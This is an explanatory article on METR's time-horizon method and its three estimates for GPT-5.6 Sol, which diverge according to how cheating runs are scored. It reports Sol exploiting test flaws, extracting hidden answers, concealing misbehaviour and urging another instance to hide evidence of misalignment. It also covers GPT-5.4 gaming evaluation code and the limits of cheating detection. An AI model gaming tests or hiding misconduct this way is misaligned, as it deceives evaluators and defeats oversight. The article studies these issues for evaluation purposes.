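# METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

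## What a 50% time horizon is and how METR calculates it

A 50% time horizon measures how hard a task an AI model can handle by the time a skilled person would need for the same task. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to more than thirty models. On 26 June 2026 it published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all calculated from the same test runs with the same formula. METR (2026) put them at about 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated, and endorsed none of them.

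METR is short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research. It says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a large language model. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day as METR's report, called Sol the company's flagship and announced a limited preview of it alongside a mid-range model, Terra, and a cheap one, Luna. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reported the general release on 10 July.

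Most AI benchmarks give the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves. That share stops being informative once models solve nearly all the tasks, and a percentage on one benchmark can't be converted into a percentage on another. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described the work as a search for a single vertical axis on which to plot models from many different years. METR used the time that tasks take people. Models tend to succeed at tasks that take people seconds and fail at tasks that take people days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out a way to find the task length in between at which a given model succeeds half the time.

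### How long a task is

The tasks are mostly software work. At the short end, a person takes three seconds to answer a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

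To get these lengths, METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and a bonus for finishing and for finishing faster than others. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Completion times differ between people by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and Rein said METR did not want one very slow worker to dominate the figure.

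METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean. Kwa and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model: they got bored, lacked the particular expertise, or could earn more under the payment scheme by giving up early. They also conceded that keeping only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, which often fewer than half of the contractors finished. On the other hand, the contractors don't know the project when they start, which makes tasks look longer. On a few real issues from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale is therefore best thought of as an hour's work by a competent newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire.

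If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Rein's example was the task of finding two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. He thought METR had no human completion time for it. Timed and estimated lengths are both rough. In a March 2026 technical note, METR calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

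### Runs and scores

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The model works inside a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools. For Sol, METR used its ReAct harness, named after a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model issues commands and sees the results until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. METR typically makes about eight runs per task, though its public results page lists six.

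A program in the test environment then scores the submission. Many tasks allow only a pass or a fail. Others return a score between 0 and 1, which METR converts into a pass or a fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. The threshold is usually the target that the human workers also had to reach. For a handful of research-engineering tasks with a fixed length of eight hours, it is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. The result for each task is a success rate, such as six passes in eight runs.

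People then check the automatic scores. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may have exploited a flaw in the test. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide how to score them. The three estimates for Sol diverge at this step.

### The fitted curve

METR summarises a model's results with a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

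p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task and t is the length of that task. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. METR finds h and β for each model by fitting the curve to that model's runs. When a task is exactly as long as h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. So h is the 50% time horizon, whatever the value of β.

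The slope β governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Its effect is easier to see in terms of odds. Rearranging the formula (with natural logarithms) gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so that with β = 1 a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of one to two, or a 33% chance of success. For three values of β the curve gives these chances:

| Task length | β = 0.6 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
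| A quarter of h | 70% | 80% | 94% |
| Equal to h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice h | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Four times h | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. The task length at which the model succeeds with probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β). *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to the measure by the company Metavert, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both taken from METR's data file. Those values imply a shallow slope, with a β of roughly 0.6 (the left-hand column of the table). At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours still has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

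METR's method is related to item response theory in educational testing, where statisticians use a similar curve to estimate a pupil's ability and the difficulty of each question together, from everyone's answers. METR instead uses the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty, so it only has to estimate the model's ability. The advantage is that each model's horizon, including Sol's, depends on its own runs and the task lengths, not on other models' results.

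To fit the curve, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where S is the share of runs at the task that passed, p is the probability from the curve and w is the weight of the task. Because the logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, the fit pays a heavy price for a failure at a task that the curve makes almost certain, or for a pass at one that it makes almost impossible.

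The weights correct for near-duplicates. Many tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the rest. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What the confidence intervals cover

METR reports a 95% confidence interval with each horizon, which it calculates by resampling its data, a method called the bootstrap. To create a new dataset, it draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. Some families therefore appear more than once and others not at all. METR then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the new h. Kwa and colleagues repeated this procedure 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95%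 of the resulting horizons.

These intervals are wide. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the 2025 paper's main authors used this estimate as an example and said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than this suggests, because a sample of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

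The resampling accounts for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how individual runs turned out. It treats each task's length as fixed, so it doesn't account for errors in the human times. It also doesn't account for doubt about whether a pass should have counted as one.

### Reading a horizon

For example, METR estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. The 50% largely reflects the mix of tasks near that length, rather than an even chance of success on each one. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and sometimes passed and sometimes failed the rest.

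The time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human labour. People often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Metavert, for instance, introduces METR's subject as how long an AI system can work on its own before it needs human intervention. METR rejects this reading. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it can write in one go code that a person would build up in stages. GPT-5 could therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under that time, and its horizon sets no limit on how long it can keep running.

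Adding independent problems does not make a task longer either. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR reserves long task lengths for work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in eight hours. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to their own contractors, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task, the human horizon was about an hour and a half. They thought this was artificially low because many contractors had quit early to improve their earnings, but it still shows that the scale corresponds only loosely to what one person achieves in the stated time. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times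 shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. A 50% chance of success is also too low for delegating work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

METR tested Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a set of 228 tasks that it introduced in January 2026 to replace an earlier set of 170. The 66 shortest tasks are single steps that take a person seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and the other five are eight-hour research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. The tasks form about 80 families of between one and 20 tasks each. A horizon estimate depends on the task set as well as the model. When METR moved from the old set to the new one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to just over three and a half hours.

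METR revised the suite mainly to add long tasks, since the best models were already solving most of the short ones. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR has measured human times for only five of these, one fewer than in the old suite, and relies on estimates for the other 26. No task is longer than 30 hours.

Kwa and colleagues pointed out that measuring a horizon accurately requires many tasks of about that length which the model passes about half the time. By May 2026 METR was running short of such tasks. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* relayed METR's explanation for the imprecision, which was that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. On 8 May METR added a notice to its results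 page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Seven weeks later it published its three estimates for Sol, of which only one, 11.3 hours, is below 16 hours.

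## The three estimates, and how the same runs produce them

For the evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of Sol and to a variant described as "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. METR ran Sol on the TH1.1 tasks and began to calculate a horizon in the usual way, but the result depended heavily on which runs it identified as cheating.

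### What METR counted as cheating

METR defines cheating on its task suite as behaviour that improves a model's results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, rather than by solving the task within the expected constraints. Exploiting a bug, which is a flaw the task's builders overlooked, may not break any written instruction, whereas using a disallowed strategy breaks the task's rules even when nothing in the environment prevents it.

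METR gives two examples of cheating from Sol's runs. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that has learned something about the tests may still have to write a program that passes them, but it has little left to do if it has found the answer. METR's scoring rules nevertheless treat all cheating runs alike.

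Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated on its ReAct harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported this as the highest rate among all publicly tested models, omitting the harness. That omission matters because METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small set of development tasks, and the comparison excludes models it tested only in other harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. With different wording, Sol might have cheated in fewer runs, and the three estimates might have been closer together.

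The record also covers only the cheating that METR detected. If METR missed cheating in a run that the scoring program passed, that run counts as an ordinary pass in all three estimates. An "honest run" here means one in which METR found no cheating.

### The three figures

METR's standard method is to mark cheating runs as failures. For Sol it also tried discarding them and counting them as successes, with these results:

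| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None |

For a person working 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half and 71 hours is nearly two weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* converted 270 hours into nearly seven working weeks. The interval around the 71-hour estimate extends up to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

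METR gives only a lower bound for the largest estimate, with no interval, and says that the estimate lies well beyond the range the suite can measure reliably. Even that lower bound is almost 24 times the smallest estimate.

METR's standard interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, and scoring the runs in either of the other two ways gives an estimate above that range. The interval covers chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not uncertainty about how to score them.

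### What METR has not published

METR says that Sol's cheating rate was the highest of its kind but doesn't give the rate, the total number of runs or the number in which it found cheating. It doesn't list the affected tasks either, although it says that discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for "several informative long-horizon tasks". It also doesn't report the slope of any of the three curves, an 80% horizon, or whether the runs came from the final version of Sol, the railfree version or both.

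This makes Sol unusual among the models METR has measured. METR's results page links to its raw data and analysis code, so anyone can recalculate the horizons there or try a different scoring rule. Sol is not on that page, where the last addition listed is the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the public data by two UC Berkeley statisticians in October, covers 228 tasks and 26 models. The last of those models is also Claude Mythos, although Sol had been on general release for about three months by then.

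METR says it publishes a horizon there once a model is public and METR has an estimate "that we can stand behind". Sol's absence fits that policy, since METR endorsed none of the three figures. But METR also says it has limited capacity and skips some releases, so Sol could be missing for another reason.

Confidentiality may also have limited what METR could release. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it is free to publish any part of the evaluation that relies only on information that is now public. It doesn't say whether that includes the detailed results of Sol's runs.

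Nobody outside METR can reproduce the three estimates without those results, but the effect of the scoring rules is easy to reproduce with made-up data.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not meant to match Sol's results. Suppose a model makes 20 runs on tasks that take a person one hour, and 18 pass. Of another 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, 8 pass without cheating, 5 fail without cheating and 7 involve cheating.

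Taking logarithms of the odds formula for METR's curve, where t is the task length, h the 50% horizon and β the slope, gives

log₂(odds) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Each doubling of the task length therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds by β, and the logarithm reaches zero at the horizon.

With only two task lengths and two unknowns, h and β, the best-fitting curve passes exactly through both observed pass rates. The one-hour tasks have 18 passes and 2 failures under every treatment, so their odds of passing are 9, and log₂ 9 is 3.170. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings.

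If the seven cheating runs count as failures, the 16-hour tasks have 8 passes and 12 failures. The odds of passing are 8/12, or 0.667, with a logarithm of −0.585. Over the four doublings from one hour to 16 hours, the logarithm falls by 3.170 + 0.585 = 3.755, which is 0.939 per doubling. It therefore reaches zero 3.170/0.939 = 3.38 doublings after one hour, which gives a horizon of 2 to the power 3.38, or 10.4 hours.

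The same steps give the other two horizons:

| | Failures | Discarded | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 16-hour tasks | 8 of 20 | 8 of 13 | 15 of 20 |
| Pass rate | 40% | 62% | 75% |
| Odds | 0.667 | 1.6 | 3 |
| log₂(odds) | −0.585 | 0.678 | 1.585 |
| β = (3.170 − log₂(odds))/4 | 0.939 | 0.623 | 0.396 |
| Doublings from one hour to 50% | 3.38 | 5.09 | 8 |
| 50% time horizon | 10.4 hours | 34 hours | 256 hours |

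From left to right, the pass rate on the 16-hour tasks less than doubles, but the horizon becomes about 25 times longer, mainly because of where each curve crosses 50%. When the cheating runs count as failures, the model passes most of the one-hour tasks and fewer than half of the 16-hour tasks, so the curve crosses 50% between two task lengths that have results. Under the other two treatments, the model passes more than half of even the longest tasks. The crossing point is then beyond all the data, and the formula finds it by extending the curve at the slope set by the shorter tasks. Extra passes on the 16-hour tasks raise the far end of the curve and also flatten it, and a flatter curve takes many more doublings of task length to fall to 50%.

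Most of the jump comes from the curve flattening. If the slope is fixed at 0.939, its value when the cheating runs count as failures, and only h can change, then counting those runs as successes gives a horizon of about 36 hours rather than 256. With the slope fixed, the curve no longer passes exactly through both points.

Fixing the slope in advance is a realistic alternative. METR's headline method fits a separate slope for each model, but in a research note METR also tried a single slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well both versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope might therefore bring METR's estimates for Sol closer together, though how much would depend on the unpublished results.

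METR's real fit also uses many more than two task lengths, so its curve can't pass through every pass rate, and changing a few results at one length affects it less. The mechanism is still the same. The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 hours and more than 270 hours both come from extending a curve past the data.

The example also shows why it matters which runs METR counted as successes. METR writes that it got the largest estimate by counting "the cheating attempts as legitimate successes". But a cheating attempt can fail. A model might look at the hidden tests and still submit a program that doesn't pass them, or try an exploit that doesn't work. METR doesn't say whether it counted such attempts as successes, or only the cheating runs that the scoring program had passed.

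Suppose the scoring program had failed two of the seven cheating runs in the invented data. Counting all seven as successes still gives 256 hours, but leaving those two as failures gives 13 passes out of 20 on the 16-hour tasks and a horizon of about 47 hours. Changing how two runs out of 40 are scored makes a fivefold difference, so the figure of more than 270 hours is hard to interpret without knowing which rule METR used.

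### What each treatment assumes about honest ability

The important unknown in estimating what Sol could have done without cheating is q, the share of cheating runs that would have succeeded if the model had worked honestly. Nobody can observe q directly, because the model did cheat in those runs.

In the example, 7q of the seven cheating runs would have passed. Adding them to the 8 honest passes gives an honest pass rate on the 16-hour tasks of

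(8 + 7q)/20

Counting cheating runs as failures is the same as setting q to 0, which gives 8/20, or 40%. Counting them as successes sets q to 1 and gives 15/20, or 75%.

Discarding the cheating runs also implies a value of q, though less obviously. It leaves 8 passes in 13 honest runs, or 62%. Setting q to 8/13 in the formula gives the same result, since 7 × 8/13 is about 4.3 and (8 + 4.3)/20 is also 62%. Discarding the cheating runs therefore assumes that, without cheating, the model would have passed them at the same rate as its honest runs on the same tasks.

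This holds for any task with at least one honest run. Let a be the number of honest passes, b the number of honest failures and c the number of cheating runs. If the cheating runs would have succeeded at the honest rate, a/(a + b), then the total number of passes would be

a + c × a/(a + b) = a(a + b + c)/(a + b)

Dividing by all a + b + c runs leaves a/(a + b), which is the pass rate after discarding.

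The analysis above treats the three figures as estimates of honest ability. An evaluator could also count cheating runs as failures because the model broke the rules, without judging whether it would have succeeded honestly. The result is then a score under the rules of the test and doesn't depend on q.

In the example, the horizon is 10 hours if q is zero, 15 hours if it is a quarter, 25 hours if it is a half, 55 hours if it is three quarters and 256 hours if it is one. An error in q therefore changes the horizon much more near the top of the range than near the bottom. Someone who thinks that nearly all of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly needs to know q very precisely to give a useful estimate of the horizon. A sceptic who only knows that q is somewhere between zero and a quarter can still place the horizon between 10 and 15 hours.

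### The order of the three estimates

On any single task with honest runs left, discarding gives a pass rate between those of the other two treatments, or equal to one of them. The three pass rates are:

- a/(a + b + c) if the cheating runs are failures
- a/(a + b) if they are discarded
- (a + c)/(a + b + c) if they are successes

Discarding the cheating runs gives the same a passes as counting those runs as failures, but out of fewer runs, so the pass rate can't be lower. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the same b failures as discarding them, but out of more runs, so the failure rate can't be higher and the pass rate can't be lower. Two of the rates are equal when the honest runs all had the same result. For instance, if every honest run failed, the pass rate is zero whether the cheating runs are discarded or counted as failures.

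The argument fails for a task on which the model cheated in every run. Then a and b are both zero, and the pass rate after discarding is 0/0, which is undefined. The task can't be included in the fit, so the curve depends only on the remaining tasks. If their weights stay the same, leaving the task out gives the same curve as including it with the pass rate that curve predicts for it. Discarding therefore sets q for this task to a prediction from the model's results on other tasks.

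The horizon from discarding can then fall outside the range of the other two. In another invented case, a model honestly passes 18 of 20 runs on one-hour tasks and 15 of 20 on 16-hour tasks. It also makes 20 runs on a second batch of one-hour tasks and cheats in every one. Discarding those runs removes the second batch, and the horizon is 256 hours, as before. Counting them as successes gives the model 38 passes in 40 runs on one-hour tasks. The curve now starts higher, at odds of 19 instead of 9, but still passes through the same point at 16 hours. It is therefore steeper and falls to 50% at about 83 hours, much sooner than the 256 hours from discarding.

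Sol's estimates did follow the same order as the pass rates on a single task, with 71 hours between 11.3 and more than 270. The tasks that METR lost were long ones, and extra passes on long tasks usually lengthen a horizon, unlike the short-task passes in the invented case. But the order depends on Sol's particular runs, and the formula alone doesn't guarantee it.

Several tasks dropped out entirely, which also suggests that Sol cheated nearly every time on certain tasks, perhaps because they had a weakness that it reliably found. METR normally makes at least six runs per task, and a task drops out only if all of them are cheating runs. If Sol had cheated at random in half of its runs on long tasks, this would happen to only about one task in 64, and the suite has just 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

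METR's data for earlier models show similar clustering in passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. If cheating clusters in the same way, running the same tasks again would do little to fill the gaps, because most of the new runs on those tasks would also be cheating runs.

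## Counting cheating runs as failures gives 11.3 hours

The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, follows METR's (2026) standard rule, which counts a cheating run as a failure even if the scoring program passed it.

### Why METR scores cheating as failure

A cheating run often doesn't do the work the task requires. When Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, it didn't show that it could work out the answer itself. Real problems of that kind don't come with a hidden file for the model to find. The time horizon is supposed to reflect how hard a task the model can handle, and counting the run as a pass would inflate it.

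Scoring every model by the same rule also keeps their time horizons comparable. If METR had counted Sol's cheating runs as successes and older models' cheating runs as failures, part of the difference between their horizons would come from the change in scoring.

The scoring rule also affects developers' incentives. If exploits counted as passes, a company could lengthen a model's horizon by training it to find flaws in tests. Discarding the runs creates a subtler version of the same problem, because a model that cheated only on tasks it would otherwise fail would have those failures removed from its record. Neither approach works when cheating runs count as failures, because a model that makes an honest attempt instead of using an exploit can only gain passes.

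Counting cheating runs as failures also has the advantage of requiring fewer judgements. Reviewers only need to classify the runs that the scoring program passed, since a failed run stays a failure whether or not the model cheated. If they discard cheating runs instead, they also have to classify the failed runs correctly. In the previous section's invented data, a model passes 18 of 20 runs on one-hour tasks, and on 16-hour tasks it has 8 honest passes, 5 honest failures and 7 cheating runs. If reviewers decide that two of the five failures also involved cheating, discarding cheating runs leaves 8 passes in 11 runs, and the horizon rises from 34 hours to about 150. If cheating runs count as failures, it stays at 10.4 hours.

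The 11.3-hour estimate is the only one of the three within the range that METR considers reliable, although the upper end of its interval falls outside that range.

### Delivered work and honest ability

One way to read 11.3 hours is as the task length at which Sol produces a passing result within the rules half the time. This reading requires no assumption about q, the share of cheating runs that would have succeeded honestly. It is the more useful reading for someone deciding whether to give Sol a long task under similar conditions.

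Even so, a run that fails under METR's rule can still deliver what the task asked for. In the task where Sol's intermediate submissions revealed information about the hidden tests, the rule gives the same score whether Sol wrote a working program that a client would want or one that passes those tests but breaks on other inputs.

In another respect the rule is lenient, because it scores a disguised failure the same as a run in which the model submits nothing. If a client relies on the result, a disguised failure can do much more harm than an open one, which only wastes some time. METR listed concealing misbehaviour, along with cheating, among Sol's undesirable tendencies, and The Decoder reported that the model tried to cover its tracks.

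The 11.3-hour horizon is also specific to the instructions the model was given. If METR is right that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, better wording could lengthen this horizon without any change to the model.

The other reading, that 11.3 hours measures what Sol could do honestly, does require q to be zero. It would be zero if Sol cheated only on tasks it couldn't solve honestly. If Sol sometimes cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, 11.3 hours is too low.

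The 11.3-hour figure is best treated as a lower bound on Sol's ability without cheating. If METR classified the runs correctly, counting cheating runs as failures gives the lowest honest pass rate on each task that is consistent with the results. That probably gives the lowest time horizon too, because the tasks on which Sol cheated in every run were long. The bound could still be off because of chance variation in the tasks and runs, which is why METR's interval starts at 5 hours.

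The difference between the two readings is clearest when models cheat at different rates. In the invented data, the model passes 8 of its 13 honest runs on 16-hour tasks. A second model with the same honest success rate that never cheats would have a horizon of 34 hours, compared with 10.4 for the first. That gap correctly reflects that the second model delivers more work, but it is misleading as a measure of honest ability, which is the same for both models.

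### From reward hacking in 2025 to GPT-5.4

METR had been dealing with this problem for more than a year before it tested Sol. In April 2025 it published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and on 5 June it published a post called *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. METR wrote that in the previous few months it had seen increasingly clear examples of AI systems trying to cheat and get impossibly high scores.

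Reviewers can spot possible cheating from an impossibly high score, such as when a program appears to finish a long calculation in no time. On a pass-or-fail task, however, a pass obtained by cheating looks the same as any other until somebody examines the run.

METR still gave a single time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

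The scoring rule seems to have made a much bigger difference for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. METR added this model to its results page on 10 April, with an estimate of 5 hours 42 minutes. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that the estimate rises to about 13 hours if runs where the model manipulated the evaluation code count as successes.

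The 13-hour figure may well be right, but the evidence for it is weak. METR's results page gives one horizon per model, so it supports the 5.7-hour figure but can't confirm the higher one. Smith's article carries an "AI-Generated" label and attributes the results to an unnamed observer. It also wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate on its own.

If it is right, counting cheating as success multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by about 2.3, whereas for Sol the factor is almost 24 at the least. This factor can grow much faster than the number of cheating runs, so the difference doesn't mean that Sol cheated ten times as often. Suppose the model in the invented data had cheated in three of its 16-hour runs rather than seven, and had failed without cheating in nine rather than five. Its horizon would be 10.4 hours with the cheating runs counted as failures and 21 hours with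 them counted as successes, about twice as long. With seven cheating runs, counting them as successes multiplies the horizon by about 25.

Slightly more than doubling the number of cheating runs is therefore enough to widen the gap from twofold to 25-fold. With three cheating runs, the curve crosses 50% just beyond the longest tasks in the data, but with seven it crosses far beyond them. Similarly, both reported estimates for GPT-5.4 are below 16 hours, while Sol's higher estimate is many times longer than any task in the suite.

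### Sol beside Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Taken at face value, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol just behind Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, and further behind the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Transformer described Sol's result as roughly on a par with Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Mythos. On this estimate, OpenAI's new flagship would only have matched a model Anthropic released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

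Compared with OpenAI's own models, however, 11.3 hours looks like ordinary progress. It is about twice the 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, which was three to four months old when METR reported on Sol. METR estimates that time horizons since 2023 have doubled about every 131 days, or a little over four months.

Both the ranking and the rate of progress are uncertain. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours and overlaps most of Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The difference of about 40 minutes between Sol and Opus 4.6 is far too small to show which has the longer time horizon.

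Two models with similar 50% horizons can also differ substantially on shorter tasks. METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are only eight minutes apart at 50%, but their 80% horizons are 54 and 90 minutes. Without an 80% horizon for Sol, we can't tell whether it matches Opus 4.6 on tasks of an hour or two, which a user might expect to rely on it for.

The comparison suggests that Sol completed METR's long tasks within the rules about as reliably as Opus 4.6 did, but it is probably unfair to Sol as a measure of ability. Sol cheated unusually often, so METR counted more of its runs as failures for cheating. Sol's horizon leaves out any honest successes it would have had in those runs, and models that cheated less have lost fewer such successes.

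### How METR looks for cheating

All of this assumes that METR found the cheating and labelled it correctly. METR says a full evaluation involves about a thousand runs. Software and staff flag the suspicious ones, and several reviewers decide how to score them. At this stage METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text it processes, because a model that ran out may have failed for that reason alone. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

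METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought. A log of commands shows that a model opened a file, but the model's reasoning may show why, which can help a reviewer tell whether it came across an answer while exploring or went looking for it. METR noted that OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR also described Sol's misbehaviour as fairly overt, which suggests that much of the cheating was easy to recognise.

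METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI reported incidents to METR that included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Those incidents make it harder to assume that a run was honest just because nobody noticed anything wrong with it, though they don't show that METR missed any cheating on its own tasks.

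The human checks also correct mistaken flags better than missed cheating, because reviewers examine only flagged runs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and that the initial search flags 90 of them along with 45 honest runs. Careful reviewers will clear the 45 honest runs, but they will never see the other 10 cheating runs. Any of those 10 that the scoring program passed will count as successes.

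The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which at six runs each makes 186 runs. If ten cheating runs in a thousand went undetected and all ten were among those 186, they would make up more than 5% of the results that largely determine a horizon of this length. METR's report on Sol doesn't estimate how many cheating runs its search missed, or how often its reviewers disagreed.

The incentive argument for the rule has the same weakness. Developers can still gain from cheating that METR misses, because the rule only removes the gain from cheating it detects. If a later model cheated as often as Sol but hid it better, its horizon under the standard rule would be longer for that reason alone. METR has expressed a related safety concern, saying it could become more worried about future models if they showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection.

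One developer's experience suggests that cheating can easily escape notice at first. In *Sol loves to cheat*, jumploops (2026) described building a supervisor agent that passed design and programming work to other agents, and trying it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The system reached 94% before the developer discovered that Sol had started to cheat. This is a single account involving a different benchmark and a custom harness, so it can't be used to estimate how much cheating METR missed, but it does indicate that Sol's cheating wasn't confined to METR's tasks or harness.

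### What could go wrong with the labels

Labelling errors can come from flaws in the tasks themselves. When METR (2026) prepared TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its old suite and changed the definitions of another 40, together about a third of the suite. It usually did so because a task had a confusing description, was easy to reward-hack, or had an error in its scoring function. METR had already published horizons based on the old suite.

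These faults can mislead a reviewer in different ways. A model that misreads a confusing description may, without trying to cheat, use a method the task's author meant to rule out. A weakness in a task can let a model pass without doing the work. A faulty scoring function can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one even when the model did nothing improper. METR's repairs presumably made such errors rarer, but Sol still found things to exploit.

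METR also doesn't say how it scored runs in which an attempt to cheat didn't help the model. Its definition of cheating covers only behaviour that improves the model's results, but it says that it marks "cheating attempts" as failures. A model might try to read the hidden tests, get nothing, and then solve the task properly. This run contains a cheating attempt but isn't cheating by METR's definition, and marking it as a failure would remove an honest success.

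The definition is also hard to apply because it refers to the "expected evaluation constraints", which a task may not spell out. Suppose a task asks for the fastest possible program for a fixed set of inputs, and the model stores the answers to those inputs in advance. An engineer whose inputs never change might call this a sensible optimisation, while a task author who wanted a faster algorithm would call it cheating. Even after discussion, reviewers may not find enough in the task's instructions to settle the case.

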